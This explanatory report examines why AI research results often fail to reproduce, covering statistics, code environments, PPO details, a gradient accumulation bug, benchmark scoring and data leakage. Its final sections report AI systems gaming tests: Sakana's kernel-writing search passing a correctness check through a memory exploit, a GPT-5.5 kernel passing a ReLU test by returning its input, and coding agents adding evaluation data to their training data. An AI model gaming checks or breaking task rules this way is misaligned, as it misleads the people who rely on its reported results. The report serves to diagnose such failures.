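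Of the seven papers with code and data, five were successes, one was a partial success and one failed. Of the fifteen with data only, one was a success, four were partial successes, five failed and five produced no result. The team's main rates count full and partial successes together, at 6 out of 7 (86%) and 5 out of 15 (33%).

A "success" here means that every experiment the team completed agreed with the paper, but the team left some experiments incomplete for every paper that shared code. One of the successes is based on a single experiment out of ten. The team tested the one failure among the papers with code much more thoroughly, completing about three quarters of its 31 experiments, and none matched. A paper needed only one matching experiment to be a partial success. Counting only full successes changes the rates to 71% and 7%. Counting the eight dropped papers as failures gives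 11 out of 30 overall, or 37%.

The bigger problem is that the sample is so small that, with seven papers, one different outcome moves the rate by 14 percentage points. A standard 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with a result, is 49% to 97% for 6 out of 7 and 15% to 58% for 5 out of 15. If sharing code made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 6% of the time. Authors who share code may also be more careful in other ways. The study is decent evidence that sharing code helps, but it can't establish that 86% of shared code works.

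The team also concluded that poorly documented or incomplete code doesn't matter much, as long as the authors share it. The evidence for this is even weaker. Outsiders can find faults only in code they can see, and six of the seven papers with visible code were reproduced, so most faults would be found in reproducible papers whatever their real effect. The team's statistical model used 20 kinds of problem to sort 22 papers, with none held back for testing, and such a model can fit almost any pattern. The warning about data has somewhat better support. In five cases the dataset online differed from the one in the paper, and all five reproductions failed.

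### Why the rates cannot be averaged

| Study | Sample | What the team started from | What counted as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raff | 255 machine-learning papers that interested him | The paper, without the authors' code | At least 75% of claims confirmed | 63.5% |
| Wieling and colleagues | 10 language-processing papers | Authors' code and data | Results close to those reported | 60% |
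| Arvan and colleagues | 8 random language-processing papers | Authors' code | Any results | 25% |
| Gundersen and colleagues | 7 highly cited AI papers | Authors' code and data | At least one experiment agreed | 86% |
| Gundersen and colleagues | 15 highly cited AI papers | Data, with code rewritten from the paper | At least one experiment agreed | 33% |

The unweighted average of these five rates is 54%, but that is not the success rate for any actual group of papers. Weighting each study by its number of papers gives 61%, which almost entirely reflects Raff's result, and he deliberately avoided using the released code. The teams also allowed themselves different amounts of time, from a few hours to several years.

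A stricter criterion would lower all of these figures. *From Guidelines to Practice* (2026) cites a large analysis in which only 14.03% of reproduced scores exactly matched the originals and 59.2% were worse. If authors published typical runs, reproduced scores should be better about as often as they are worse, so some authors may be publishing their luckier runs.

### From 22 papers to a whole field

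Since nobody can reproduce thousands of papers by hand, *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, including Gundersen, 2026) looks at what papers disclose. The team used a language model to record details such as whether a paper linked to code or used a public dataset, for 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. They compared the model's answers with human labels for 160 papers and found them mostly accurate.

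Among papers reporting experiments, the share with both code and public data rose from 11% to 64% over the decade, and the share with neither fell from 29% to 4%. The team estimated that the proportion of reproducible papers rose from 28% to 64%.

Nobody reproduced a paper to get that estimate. The team took the success rates from the 7 papers with code and the 15 without, and applied them to the whole field. In 2014, 68% of papers used public data. That consists of 11% with code and 57% without, so the calculation is:

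0.86 × 11% + 0.33 × 57% = 9.5% + 18.8% = 28.3%

By 2024, 64% of papers had both and 27% had public data without code:

0.86 × 64% + 0.33 × 27% = 55.0% + 8.9% = 63.9%

The team describes papers with private data as excluded, but these papers add nothing to either sum and remain in the total, so the formula in effect treats each one as a failure. Leaving them out entirely would give about 42% for 2014 and 70% for 2024. Part of the reported rise therefore comes from a move towards public data.

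The estimate also changes a great deal with the two success rates. The table below keeps the sharing figures fixed and substitutes other rates.

| Success rates used | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 86% with code, 33% without (the published estimate) | 28% | 64% |
| Full successes only: 71% with code, 7% without | 12% | 48% |
| Lower ends of the 95% intervals: 49% and 15% | 14% | 35% |
| Upper ends of the 95% intervals: 97% and 58% | 44% | 78% |
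| 25% with code, from Arvan and colleagues, and 33% without | 22% | 25% |

The two rows using interval ends exaggerate the uncertainty a little, because the true rates are unlikely to both be at the same extreme. The last row is based on eight papers and a different criterion, so it isn't a better estimate than the first. But the improvement almost disappears in that row, which shows how much the published trend depends on shared code working far more often than code rewritten from a paper.

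A rate from a few famous papers of 2012 to 2016 may not hold for 2024, for two further reasons. First, only about one paper in nine came with both code and public data in 2014, so the authors who shared were probably unusually committed to sharing. Most authors now share, including some who do so because reviewers expect it. Second, Coakley and colleagues counted code as open if the paper mentioned a link, without following the link, so an empty repository counted the same as a complete one. They call their estimate "highly uncertain".

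The growth in sharing is much better established, and it began before conferences formally asked for it. NeurIPS was the first of the five conferences to introduce a reproducibility checklist, in 2019, and others followed between 2021 and 2023. Across all five, the share of papers with code was already growing by about 4 percentage points a year from 2014 to 2018, and by about 6 a year afterwards. To test for an effect, the team compared growth before and after each conference's new rules for seven kinds of information, such as code, data and hardware. Growth was faster afterwards in only 15 of the 35 comparisons, about what would be expected by chance. Descriptions of hardware were the exception, improving faster after the new rules at every conference.

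Checklists may still have been useful. The "after" period for one conference contains only two years, and adoption has little room to speed up when 90% of authors already follow a practice. Checklists did not start the trend, but they may have kept it going.

### Missing files and broken dependencies

A link to code does not guarantee a reproduced result, as a larger study from software engineering illustrates. In *The State of Open Science in Software Engineering Research*, Muttakin, Mondal and Roy (2026) examined 1,372 papers published between 2015 and 2024 at ICSE, a leading conference in that field. Of these, 1,085 linked to supporting material, 941 of the links still worked, and 796 led to something a computer could run. The team selected 100 of these 796 packages and spent about 650 hours on them.

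Forty packages ran completely, 13 of them without changes. Another 24 ran in part, and 36 did not run at all. Of the 40 that ran completely, 14 gave the published results, 12 gave different ones and 2 produced no output. The team couldn't judge the remaining 12 because the authors had not explained how to compare the output with the paper. The success rate is 35% of the packages that ran completely and 14% of all the packages tested. It is roughly 8% of all the papers if the sample is typical and papers without runnable code count as failures. *PaperDoctor* (2026), an audit by AI agents, reports a similar gap for machine-learning papers. Of 167 planned re-runs, 132 ran but only 19 matched.

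Failure rates for software engineering research don't transfer directly to AI, but the researchers who wrote these packages study software for a living, so there is little reason to expect AI researchers to package code better. The testers' level of skill doesn't explain much of the failure rate. A second programmer, with over 15 years of experience, retried the 37 packages on which the first had failed and changed the outcome of one. Age doesn't fully explain the failures either. All four packages from 2015 and 2016 failed, but only 7 of the 22 from 2024 ran completely.

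The most common obstacle was the software environment, meaning the operating system, programming language and libraries that the code needs. It was a problem in 55 of the 60 packages that failed fully or partly. Of those 55, 47 did not specify the system, 33 did not list the required libraries, and 30 did not give version numbers. Programmers can often work around one such gap. Packages with none of these gaps ran 79% of the time, and packages with all three ran 8% of the time. Instructions were unclear or incomplete in 42 of the 60. Packages with missing data, scripts or settings files ran 15% of the time.

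Even trivial-sounding faults like these can take a whole day to find. One program stopped with a "division by zero" error, and the team took five hours to discover that the authors' command lacked an option for using the graphics processors. Resolving a circular dependency between Python libraries took nearly ten hours.

Six repositories failed in the study by Arvan and colleagues. Two had no instructions, and the team could not work out which code produced which result. A third needed a file that was no longer available for download. A fourth relied on a scoring program that the team could not install, partly because the instructions page had disappeared. A fifth crashed after running for about an hour, and the last mixed up data on two different processors. Four of the six had instructions, a list of dependencies, and scripts for training and evaluation, so including these files does not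 guarantee that the code works.

Blum and Schenkel (2025), in *Computational Reproducibility*, searched 151,759 GitHub repositories linked to computer science papers for any file describing the software environment, and found one in 46.6%. The most common kind lists libraries for Python's standard installer. Only 42.9% of these lists fix the version of every library, and 18.4% fix none. Without a version number, the installer normally fetches the newest compatible release, which may not have existed when the authors ran their experiments.

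A newer version of a library can break a program or change its results without causing an error. NumPy, the numerical Python library that appears most often in these lists, once changed the order in which it adds numbers. Computers round as they go, so a different order can give a slightly different total. About 30% of the entries for numerical libraries such as NumPy specify no version, while 98.5% of the entries for certifi, a list of trusted web security certificates that users should keep up to date, specify a particular one. Many authors probably let a tool generate the list without thinking about which versions matter.

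Blum and Schenkel didn't run any of the code, so a missing file in their count doesn't prove that the code fails. An experienced programmer can often guess the right environment. When an author gave no versions, Muttakin and colleagues chose ones from two years before publication, assuming the work had begun about then. The share of repositories with a package list for the standard installer has also grown, from 20% in 2015 to above 50% in recent years.

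For *ReproRepo*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2026) collected 7,553 problems that GitHub users had reported while trying to reproduce 1,149 machine-learning papers. The collection leaves out papers without complaints, so it can't be used to calculate a failure rate, but it does indicate what goes wrong. The largest category is "silent wrong setup", in which the program keeps running instead of crashing, but with something set up incorrectly. It accounts for 52% to 59% of the reports, depending on the conference, and includes only the cases that a user noticed.

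## Why can code run without errors and still give a wrong result?

Machine-learning code can be faulty without crashing or giving an obviously wrong result. Training keeps adjusting the model's numbers to reduce its errors even if another part of the program is faulty, so the model usually still learns something and gets a believable score. Nobody knows in advance what a new method should score, so a wrong score is hard to recognize. Faults in ordinary software tend to surface quickly because people know what the right output looks like.

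### Details that the paper leaves out

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in a game or simulation and collects points called rewards. Training makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. One of the most popular methods is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which OpenAI researchers published in 2017 as a simpler version of an older method, Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO). Both methods limit how far the agent's behaviour can change in one update, because a big change based on little experience can ruin what the agent has already learned.

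PPO does this with a rule called clipping. The program compares the probability that the updated agent gives an action with the probability that the old agent gave it. If an action goes from 20% to 30%, the ratio r is 1.5. The program also estimates the action's advantage, A, which is how much better the action turned out than expected. Training then tries to increase this quantity, averaged over many actions:

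the smaller of r × A and clip(r) × A

With the usual setting, clip(r) replaces any ratio above 1.2 with 1.2 and any ratio below 0.8 with 0.8. If r is 1.5 and A is 2, then r × A is 3 and clip(r) × A is 2.4. The objective uses the smaller value, 2.4, so making the action more likely would not raise the objective further.

*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) tested whether clipping explains PPO's advantage over TRPO, as many researchers believed. The team found nine changes besides clipping in OpenAI's standard code that the PPO paper barely mentions or leaves out. For example, the code rescales the rewards, cuts off extreme values in the agent's observations, and makes smaller updates as training goes on. The team trained agents to control simulated robots using both methods, with and without such additions. The table gives the average total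 reward, from at least 80 agents per entry.

| Method | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO without the additions | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| PPO without the additions | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with the additions | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO with the additions | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |

On Hopper, OpenAI's PPO code, which includes additions to the basic algorithm, scores 470 points higher than plain TRPO. Without the additions, PPO leads by only 99 points, and adding them to TRPO raises its score by 423. On Walker2d, plain PPO does slightly worse than plain TRPO.

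The team also concluded that the choice between PPO and TRPO makes no significant difference when both have the additions or both lack them, which goes too far. On Humanoid, TRPO with the additions beat PPO with them by 224 points, well outside the margin of error. Part of this lead may come from tuning, because the team searched for the best combination of additions for TRPO but gave PPO the standard ones. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) similarly overstates another of the team's results by describing PPO without clipping as indistinguishable from the full method. That holds on Humanoid, but on Walker2d the version without clipping scored 2,867, compared with 3,292 for the full method.

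*The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022) lists 13 details for reimplementing PPO that apply to every task and 24 for particular settings, such as Atari games or robots. One is a small constant in the routine that updates the model's parameters. OpenAI's code sets it to 0.00001, a thousand times the PyTorch default, but the original PPO paper doesn't mention it and the code has no option to change it. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, omitting any of the 37 materially changes the results. The blog post didn't test that, and it cites a study in which one of the details made little difference. A programmer doesn't know beforehand which ones matter.

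Even the official PPO code has several versions, and their reported scores differ. On the Atari game Breakout, ICLR Blog Track lists 274.8 for the version behind the paper, 114.3 for a 2018 revision and 409.3 for the January 2020 version. Different people ran these tests, so the revisions may not explain the whole difference, but a programmer trying to match "official PPO" has to choose a commit first.

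One of the details is arguably a mistake. Suppose an agent earns one point for every step that it keeps a pole balanced, and each future point counts 1% less for every step of delay. An agent that never drops the pole can expect future points worth 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. Simulations usually stop after a fixed number of steps, say 500. If the pole is still up at that point, the future is still worth 100, because the agent could have kept balancing it. Code that treats the time limit like a fall sets this value to 0 and teaches the agent that a well-balanced pole is worthless. OpenAI's PPO code fails to count the future at time limits. The blog post's writers noticed this and deliberately copied it to reproduce the official scores.

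If the official code is available, comparing it with the paper, the second of the five checks, exposes details like these. Someone with only the paper first sees a sign of trouble at the third check, when their code fails to match the reported score. Engstrom and colleagues had to give the older method the same additions, as the fourth check requires, to find out where PPO's gain came from. A textbook treatment, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), states that "the implementation is part of the algorithm". This is also true for language models. In *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Liu and Von Werra (2024) found important and often overlooked details in the code OpenAI released with its first paper on training language models from human feedback.

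### A bug in shared training libraries

Researchers almost always build their training code on shared libraries, so one fault in a library can affect thousands of projects whose own code is fine.

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The loss measures how bad the predictions were. After each batch of texts, the training program averages the loss over all the tokens and updates the model. Large batches often don't fit in a graphics processor's memory, so libraries offer gradient accumulation. The program works through the batch in pieces, adds up the adjustments (gradients) computed from each piece, and updates the model once at the end. In an example from Hugging Face's *Gradient accumulation*, four pieces of 8 texts replace one batch of 32. The update should be the same as if the program had processed the whole batch at once.

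*Bugs in LLM Training* (October 2024), a post by the training software company Unsloth, showed that splitting a batch into smaller pieces to save memory, called gradient accumulation, often didn't give the same result as processing the whole batch at once. Libraries averaged the loss within each piece and then averaged those averages, although the pieces could contain different numbers of tokens. Suppose one piece has 10 tokens with a mean loss of 4, and another has 90 tokens with a mean loss of 2. Averaging the two means gives 3, but the mean loss over all 100 tokens is 2.2.

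Averaging the means: (4 + 2) / 2 = 3.0

Weighting every token equally: (10 × 4 + 90 × 2) / 100 = 2.2

In the first calculation, each token in the short piece counts nine times as much as a token in the long one. The code doesn't crash, the loss still falls during training, and 3.0 is as believable as 2.2. If both pieces had 50 tokens, the two calculations would give the same result, so a test on texts of equal length wouldn't reveal the error.

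Unsloth tracked the fault down by training on 16 texts per update, split into anywhere from one piece of 16 to 16 pieces of one. The loss should have been the same every time, but it was higher when there were more pieces. One theory was that rounding errors in the additions caused the difference, but other researchers had already tried more precise arithmetic and the problem remained. Unsloth then removed the division by the number of tokens, and the loss curves matched. Before that change, the final weights had also differed, by about three to four times as much as rounding alone produced.

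Unsloth measured losses and weights but did not test whether the finished models gave worse answers, so it did not establish the post's claim that the bug harmed everyone's training. Unsloth's proof that the faulty loss is always too high assumes that every text has the same total loss, whatever its length. If the mean losses in the example above are swapped, the correct figure is 3.8 and the faulty one is still 3.0, which is too low.

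Unsloth credits a developer named Zhaofeng with finding the problem in 2021, three years before the widely used libraries fixed it. A user on PyTorch's forum also worked it out from two sequences of 7 and 10 tokens, in *Gradient accumulation gives different results compared to full batch*. Within two days of its post, Unsloth had helped Hugging Face with a fix for its training programs. Scaling problems continued, however, and in *Bug in gradient accumulation training_step in huggingface Trainer?*, a user of version 4.46.1 of Hugging Face's library reported that the loss was still much bigger with accumulation than without it.

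Re-running an affected project would not have revealed the bug, because the same library would repeat the mistake and give the same score. Reviewing the code works, but the review has to include the library as well as the project's own files. A maintainer can automate this check with a test that trains on the same batch twice, once whole and once split into pieces of unequal length, and compares the updates.

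### Scoring the same test in different ways

A correctly trained model can still get a misleading score from the evaluation code. In 2023 Hugging Face ran a public ranking of language models, the Open LLM Leaderboard. Users noticed that Meta's LLaMA model had a much lower score there on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the gap to the scoring programs. Three were in common use: the original from the University of California, Berkeley; HELM from Stanford University; and the Harness from the non-profit lab EleutherAI. The leaderboard used the Harness.

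All three use the same questions, each with four options labelled A to D, and put five solved examples before each question. The prompts differ in small ways, such as whether the word "Choices" comes before the options. They differ more in what counts as an answer. The original program compares the probabilities that the model gives to the four letters and takes the highest, even if the model would have written something else. HELM takes the most probable token overall, so a model that would have written "Zygote" gets no credit. The January 2023 version of the Harness compared the probabilities of the full answers, including the words after the letter. A program calculates the probability of a full answer by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, which puts long answers at a disadvantage unless the program corrects for length. For example, five tokens at 80% each give 33%, and ten give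 11%.

| Model | Original | HELM | Harness (January 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |

LLaMA-65B beats Falcon-40B by several points with two of the programs and loses to it with the third. The Harness gave the two weakest models in this table higher scores, so it was not simply stricter. Random guessing gets 25%, and Falcon-7B scores close to that by the original method but 10 points above it by the Harness. None of the three methods is obviously wrong, but scores from different methods are not comparable.

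EleutherAI's volunteers later changed the Harness to match the original program. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) addresses the same confusion with a ranking that uses standard prompts and publishes every prompt and prediction. Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard* compares several evaluation programs for GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and finds that they still use different prompts and default settings for randomness. However, the scores that developers report on that benchmark match independent runs, so different code doesn't always produce different results.

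The program that runs the model can also cause wrong results. Willison (2025) describes tests in which OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B scored differently depending on which company hosted it. Some of the companies then fixed their setups, and OpenAI published a compatibility test for them.

An outsider reproducing a score will run into this problem at the third check and may wrongly blame the model. For example, someone with a perfect copy of LLaMA-65B could have measured 48.8%, compared it with the published figure and concluded that training had failed. The fourth check requires running every model through the same scoring program instead of copying the older model's score from its paper.

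### Luck

A model that answers half of the questions on a 30-question test correctly has a score of 50%, but another 30 questions of the same difficulty could easily give 40% or 60%. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. For a proportion p and n questions, it is the square root of p × (1 − p) / n:

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 30) = 0.091, or about 9 percentage points

A 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors on each side of the score, so this score is compatible with a true ability from 32% to 68%. Reducing the standard error to 1 percentage point would take 2,500 questions.

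Researchers often use small tests. AIME'24, a popular benchmark for mathematical reasoning, has 30 questions from a competition for American school students, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on AIME'24 and two other mathematics benchmarks with 20 different seeds. The seeds changed only the random choices each model made while writing its answers, but the scores still had standard deviations of 5 to 15 points and varied most on the two smallest benchmarks.

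The team recommends averaging at least ten seeds on small tests. In its tests, a small version of DeepSeek-R1 averaged 28.7% on AIME'24 over ten seeds, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. The average is more stable than a single run, with a standard error of 4.8 / √10 = 1.5 points. But all ten runs use the same 30 questions, so averaging them doesn't reduce the uncertainty from the choice of questions. That uncertainty is roughly 7 points if the aim is to estimate how good the model is at this kind of mathematics. It matters less when comparing two models on the same questions.

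Other researchers had trained that small model further and reported gains. The reported gains for the Open-RS models were 10 to 15 points on AIME and other tests, but the best of the three got 31.3% in the team's runs. That is 2.6 points above the original model, or about 0.9 standard errors of the difference, so it could easily be due to chance. Another further-trained model, DeepScaleR, got 37.0%, about 3.2 standard errors above the original. It was also well ahead on the following year's competition, with 30.3% against 22.3%. Repeating the runs separated a real gain from an apparent one, though a single run of each model could have favoured either.

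A bigger test removes only some of the luck. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked AI coding agents to improve a program that predicts whether a US flight will leave late, and scored each result on a million flights. The score was the chance that the program ranks a randomly chosen late flight above a randomly chosen punctual one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. With so many flights, the test itself contributed an error of only about 0.0005.

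In one study, researchers ran six pairings of an agent and a language model 52 times each, with the same data, instructions and computing budget. Excluding runs that broke the task's rules, the standard deviation of scores between identical runs was typically 0.0107. The best and worst pairings' average scores differed by only 0.0095. In comparisons of two agents using the same model, with three runs each, the weaker agent came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

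A standard approximation for the number of runs a reliable comparison needs is 16 times the square of the standard deviation divided by the square of the gap. With a standard deviation of 0.0104 and a gap of 0.0067, this gives 16 × 0.0104² / 0.0067² ≈ 39 runs of each agent. For a gap of 0.0039, it gives about 113. These figures come from one task, and other tasks may be less variable. But few researchers do 39 runs, and many comparisons of coding agents use one to three runs per task.

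The third and fourth checks need to account for luck, which requires several seeds and a tolerance based on how much results vary between runs.

### Different outputs with randomness switched off

A language model often gives different answers to the same question, even when a setting called temperature is at 0. The model gives a probability for every possible next token, and the temperature controls how readily the program picks less likely ones. At 0 it always picks the most likely token, which should remove the randomness and make the answers identical.

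This is partly because rounding makes a total depend on the order of the additions, as in the NumPy example. If a program adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because rounding discards the 0.1. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A graphics processor performs many calculations at once, and a popular explanation was that they finish in an unpredictable order, which changes the order of the additions.

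*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, rejects this explanation. Repeating the same large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor gives exactly the same result each time, and the calculations that produce a language model's answer don't normally depend on which part finishes first. But servers group questions from different users into batches of varying size to save time, and the fastest way to split up the additions depends on the batch size. The answer to one person's question can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server at that moment.

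The company gave the model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York", and 8 gave it as "New York City". When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and that choice affects the rest of the answer. The company then rewrote the calculations so that the order of the additions no longer depended on the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The new code was slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26, although the company had not put much effort into making the new code fast.

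Most of these differences are harmless, as with the two descriptions of Feynman's birthplace, which are both true. But in a long mathematical solution, a different token early on can lead to a different final answer. In one of the company's reinforcement-learning experiments, small numerical differences between the program that wrote the answers and the program that learned from them built up until training collapsed. Training ran smoothly when the two programs' numbers matched exactly or when the company added a mathematical correction for the mismatch.

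Even the rewritten code guarantees identical answers only on the same hardware and software. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computer clusters, and one model's AIME'24 score varied by up to 8 points. So an outsider who carries out the third check with the authors' seed on a different machine should not expect to match the published output word for word, and a mismatch is not evidence of a fault in the code.

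### Data leakage

Data leakage occurs when a model benefits, in training or testing, from information it would not have in real use. Its score then overstates how well it will work. Suppose a model gets 70% of unfamiliar cases right, but a fifth of the test cases are copies of training cases it has memorised. It will score 76% (0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 70%), and nothing in the output will look odd.

In the best-known survey of the problem, *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023), Kapoor and Narayanan found 294 affected papers in 17 fields. Their online list, Princeton's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields by its May 2024 update. The entries come from 41 reviews by them and other researchers. One review found errors in 156 of 171 papers on predicting court decisions or similar legal work, another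 in 39 of 50 radiology papers, and another in only 3 of 15 medical papers.

The total can't be turned into a failure rate, because the reviewers chose their papers in different ways and some fields haven't been reviewed. The survey's authors suggest in AI as Normal Technology's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* that the total is "a vast underestimate". They suspect that medicine dominates the list because medical researchers look harder for mistakes. The survey covers only papers that use machine learning to answer a scientific question, such as whether a scan shows a disease, so it doesn't show how often leakage occurs in papers that propose new AI methods.

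Kapoor and Narayanan describe eight types of leakage in three groups. In the first, researchers fail to keep the training and test data apart, for instance when they fill in missing values using both sets together. In the second, the model receives an input that it shouldn't have, such as the outcome under another name. In the third, the test data differ from the situation the researchers make claims about.

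Kapoor and Narayanan examined four papers on predicting civil wars, all of which had reported that complex machine-learning models beat logistic regression, a much older and simpler statistical method. All four had leakage. One team had filled in missing values using the training and test data together, two others had reused the resulting dataset incorrectly, and another had used inputs that stood in for the outcome. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not do substantively better than logistic regression. Peer review can also miss such mistakes. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* mentions a 2020 cancer paper in *Nature* that had more than 600 citations before anyone found the leakage.

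None of the civil war errors was visible in the text of the papers. Re-running the code doesn't expose them either, because leaky code reproduces its inflated score. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore reject definitions that count a result as reproducible whenever the original code and data give the same numbers. The second check can catch leakage if the reviewer reads the data preparation code as closely as the model code. The reviewer also needs to ask whether each step makes sense, since a paper may accurately describe a leaky procedure.

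Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka disclose a clear example in their flight study. The instructions to the agents described one input as the scheduled departure time, but it was the actual departure time, which nobody could know when forecasting a delay. All the agents had the same input, so comparisons between them remain fair, but the scores don't show how predictable delays are.

The highest scores were also suspect because five of the 312 runs had broken the rules by adding the labelled evaluation data to the training data. Those five scored between 0.7855 and 0.8293, while the best run that followed the rules scored 0.7695. The million test flights stayed hidden throughout, so the higher scores may reflect better predictions. But anyone who picked the program with the highest score would have picked one that broke the rules.

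The programs that followed the rules also had a problem, because most of their average gain disappeared on flights from another year. The agents had tuned them on flights from 2006, and the hidden test flights came from the same year. On a million flights from 2007, the average gain over the starting program fell from 0.0280 to 0.0092, and 33 of the 446 programs did worse than the starting program. The authors did not test why. A re-run on the 2006 flights would have confirmed the original gains, and only the fifth check, on new inputs, revealed the drop.

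## Why do some reported gains disappear when outsiders check them?

In 2025 researchers re-examined four widely publicised sets of AI results, using public code, published scores or both. They used three tests: trying programs on inputs the developers had not seen, tuning the older methods as carefully as the new ones, and removing parts of a system to find out which produced its score. Every check changed the conclusion, although a smaller gain often remained.

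### Sakana's CUDA Engineer

A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, on a graphics processor. Programmers often write kernels with CUDA, a system from the chip company Nvidia. Faster kernels make AI models cheaper to train and run, but few people can write them well. On 20 February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, which uses language models to write kernels. It starts with an operation written in PyTorch and has the models propose several CUDA versions. It discards any version whose output doesn't match PyTorch's, times the others, and gives the models some of the correct ones as examples for the next round.

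Sakana tested the system on KernelBench, a benchmark of 250 operations. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) reported kernels at least as fast as PyTorch's for 186 of them, with a median speed-up of 1.52 times. The median over all 250 was 1.34 times. These would be useful gains, but the publicity was about kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch's, and the project page by Lange and colleagues listed one at 381 times.

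Sakana had published thousands of the kernels, so anyone could inspect them. According to Clark (2025), in *Import AI 401*, a Twitter user examined some of them and found that the system had got past the correctness check. By 24 February the company had confirmed this. In a statement quoted by Halfacree (2025), in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, Sakana blamed a "memory exploit in the evaluation code" and mentioned other loopholes in the benchmark's tasks. It apologised, said it had closed many of the loopholes, and promised a revised paper. Before the announcement, it had caught a related problem and thrown out some early results because kernels had reused the output of an earlier PyTorch run.

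*KernelBench v0.1*, by the benchmark's maintainers at Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, describes a common fault of this type. The scoring program runs PyTorch's version of the operation, which leaves the correct answer in the processor's memory. A kernel that does nothing may then receive the same piece of memory for its own output. The scoring program finds the correct answer there and accepts the kernel, which is extremely fast because it did no work. This can happen without anyone intending it, because a search that keeps the fastest kernel that passes the check will keep such a kernel if one comes up.

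Sakana sharply lowered its estimate of the real gain. CEO David Ha put it closer to 10% to 100%, or 1.1 to 2 times as fast, according to a Nikkei Asia report relayed in Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated" to speed*. The web address of the original announcement now leads to the abstract of the revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, which came out in September 2025. Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested a newer version of the system on 200 of the KernelBench tasks. The average speed-up was 3.13 times with all the tasks and 1.49 times without those that had loopholes. On a stricter benchmark that the team built, the best kernels were up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch.

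We can't tell from these figures how far the original medians were inflated, because both the system and the set of tasks had changed. But a few implausibly fast kernels raise an average much more than a median, so a reader in February 2025 would have done better to rely on the 1.34 than the 381.

### What new inputs can catch

A benchmark can also accept a wrong kernel because its tasks are too easy to pass. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, dropped 43 KernelBench tasks from its study in early 2025. In one type of task, the correct answer was the same for every input, so a kernel could pass by returning that constant without calculating anything. The maintainers have since repaired or replaced many tasks.

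Other shortcuts depend on the particular inputs in the test. In *KernelBench-Verified* (2026), Zhang, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Stanford found one in a kernel that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote for ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. The standard test used only numbers between 0 and 1, which ReLU doesn't change, so the kernel could return its input and pass, with a speed-up of 374 times. The team therefore reran kernels from seven language models on the usual inputs multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. Multiplying by −1 exposes the ReLU shortcut because the correct output is then zero.

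The team also changed the baseline by turning on a faster mode for multiplying matrices, which KernelBench had left off. Recent Nvidia processors have this mode, which rounds numbers a little more coarsely, and PyTorch users can switch it on with one line of code. The table gives GPT-5.5's average speed-up (a geometric mean) before and after both changes.

| KernelBench tasks | Original test | New inputs and faster baseline |
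|---|---|---|
| Single operations | 1.37 | 0.90 |
| Chains of operations | 1.67 | 0.85 |
| All tasks | 1.43 | 0.88 |

A figure below 1 means the kernels were slower than PyTorch. For chains of operations, the faster baseline alone cut the average speed-up from 1.67 to 0.88, and the new inputs lowered it by only another 0.03. The inputs mattered more for single operations, where they cut the average from 1.37 to 1.17 before the baseline changed. A team that added hidden inputs but kept the slow baseline would still have reported a clear speed-up.

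The average of 0.88 slightly understates the kernels' value. GPT-5.5's kernels were still faster than PyTorch on 52% of the single operations and 65% of the chains, and a developer can keep PyTorch's version wherever it is faster. The models also received the standard instructions, so a kernel that kept the more precise arithmetic was compared with a baseline that used less precise arithmetic.

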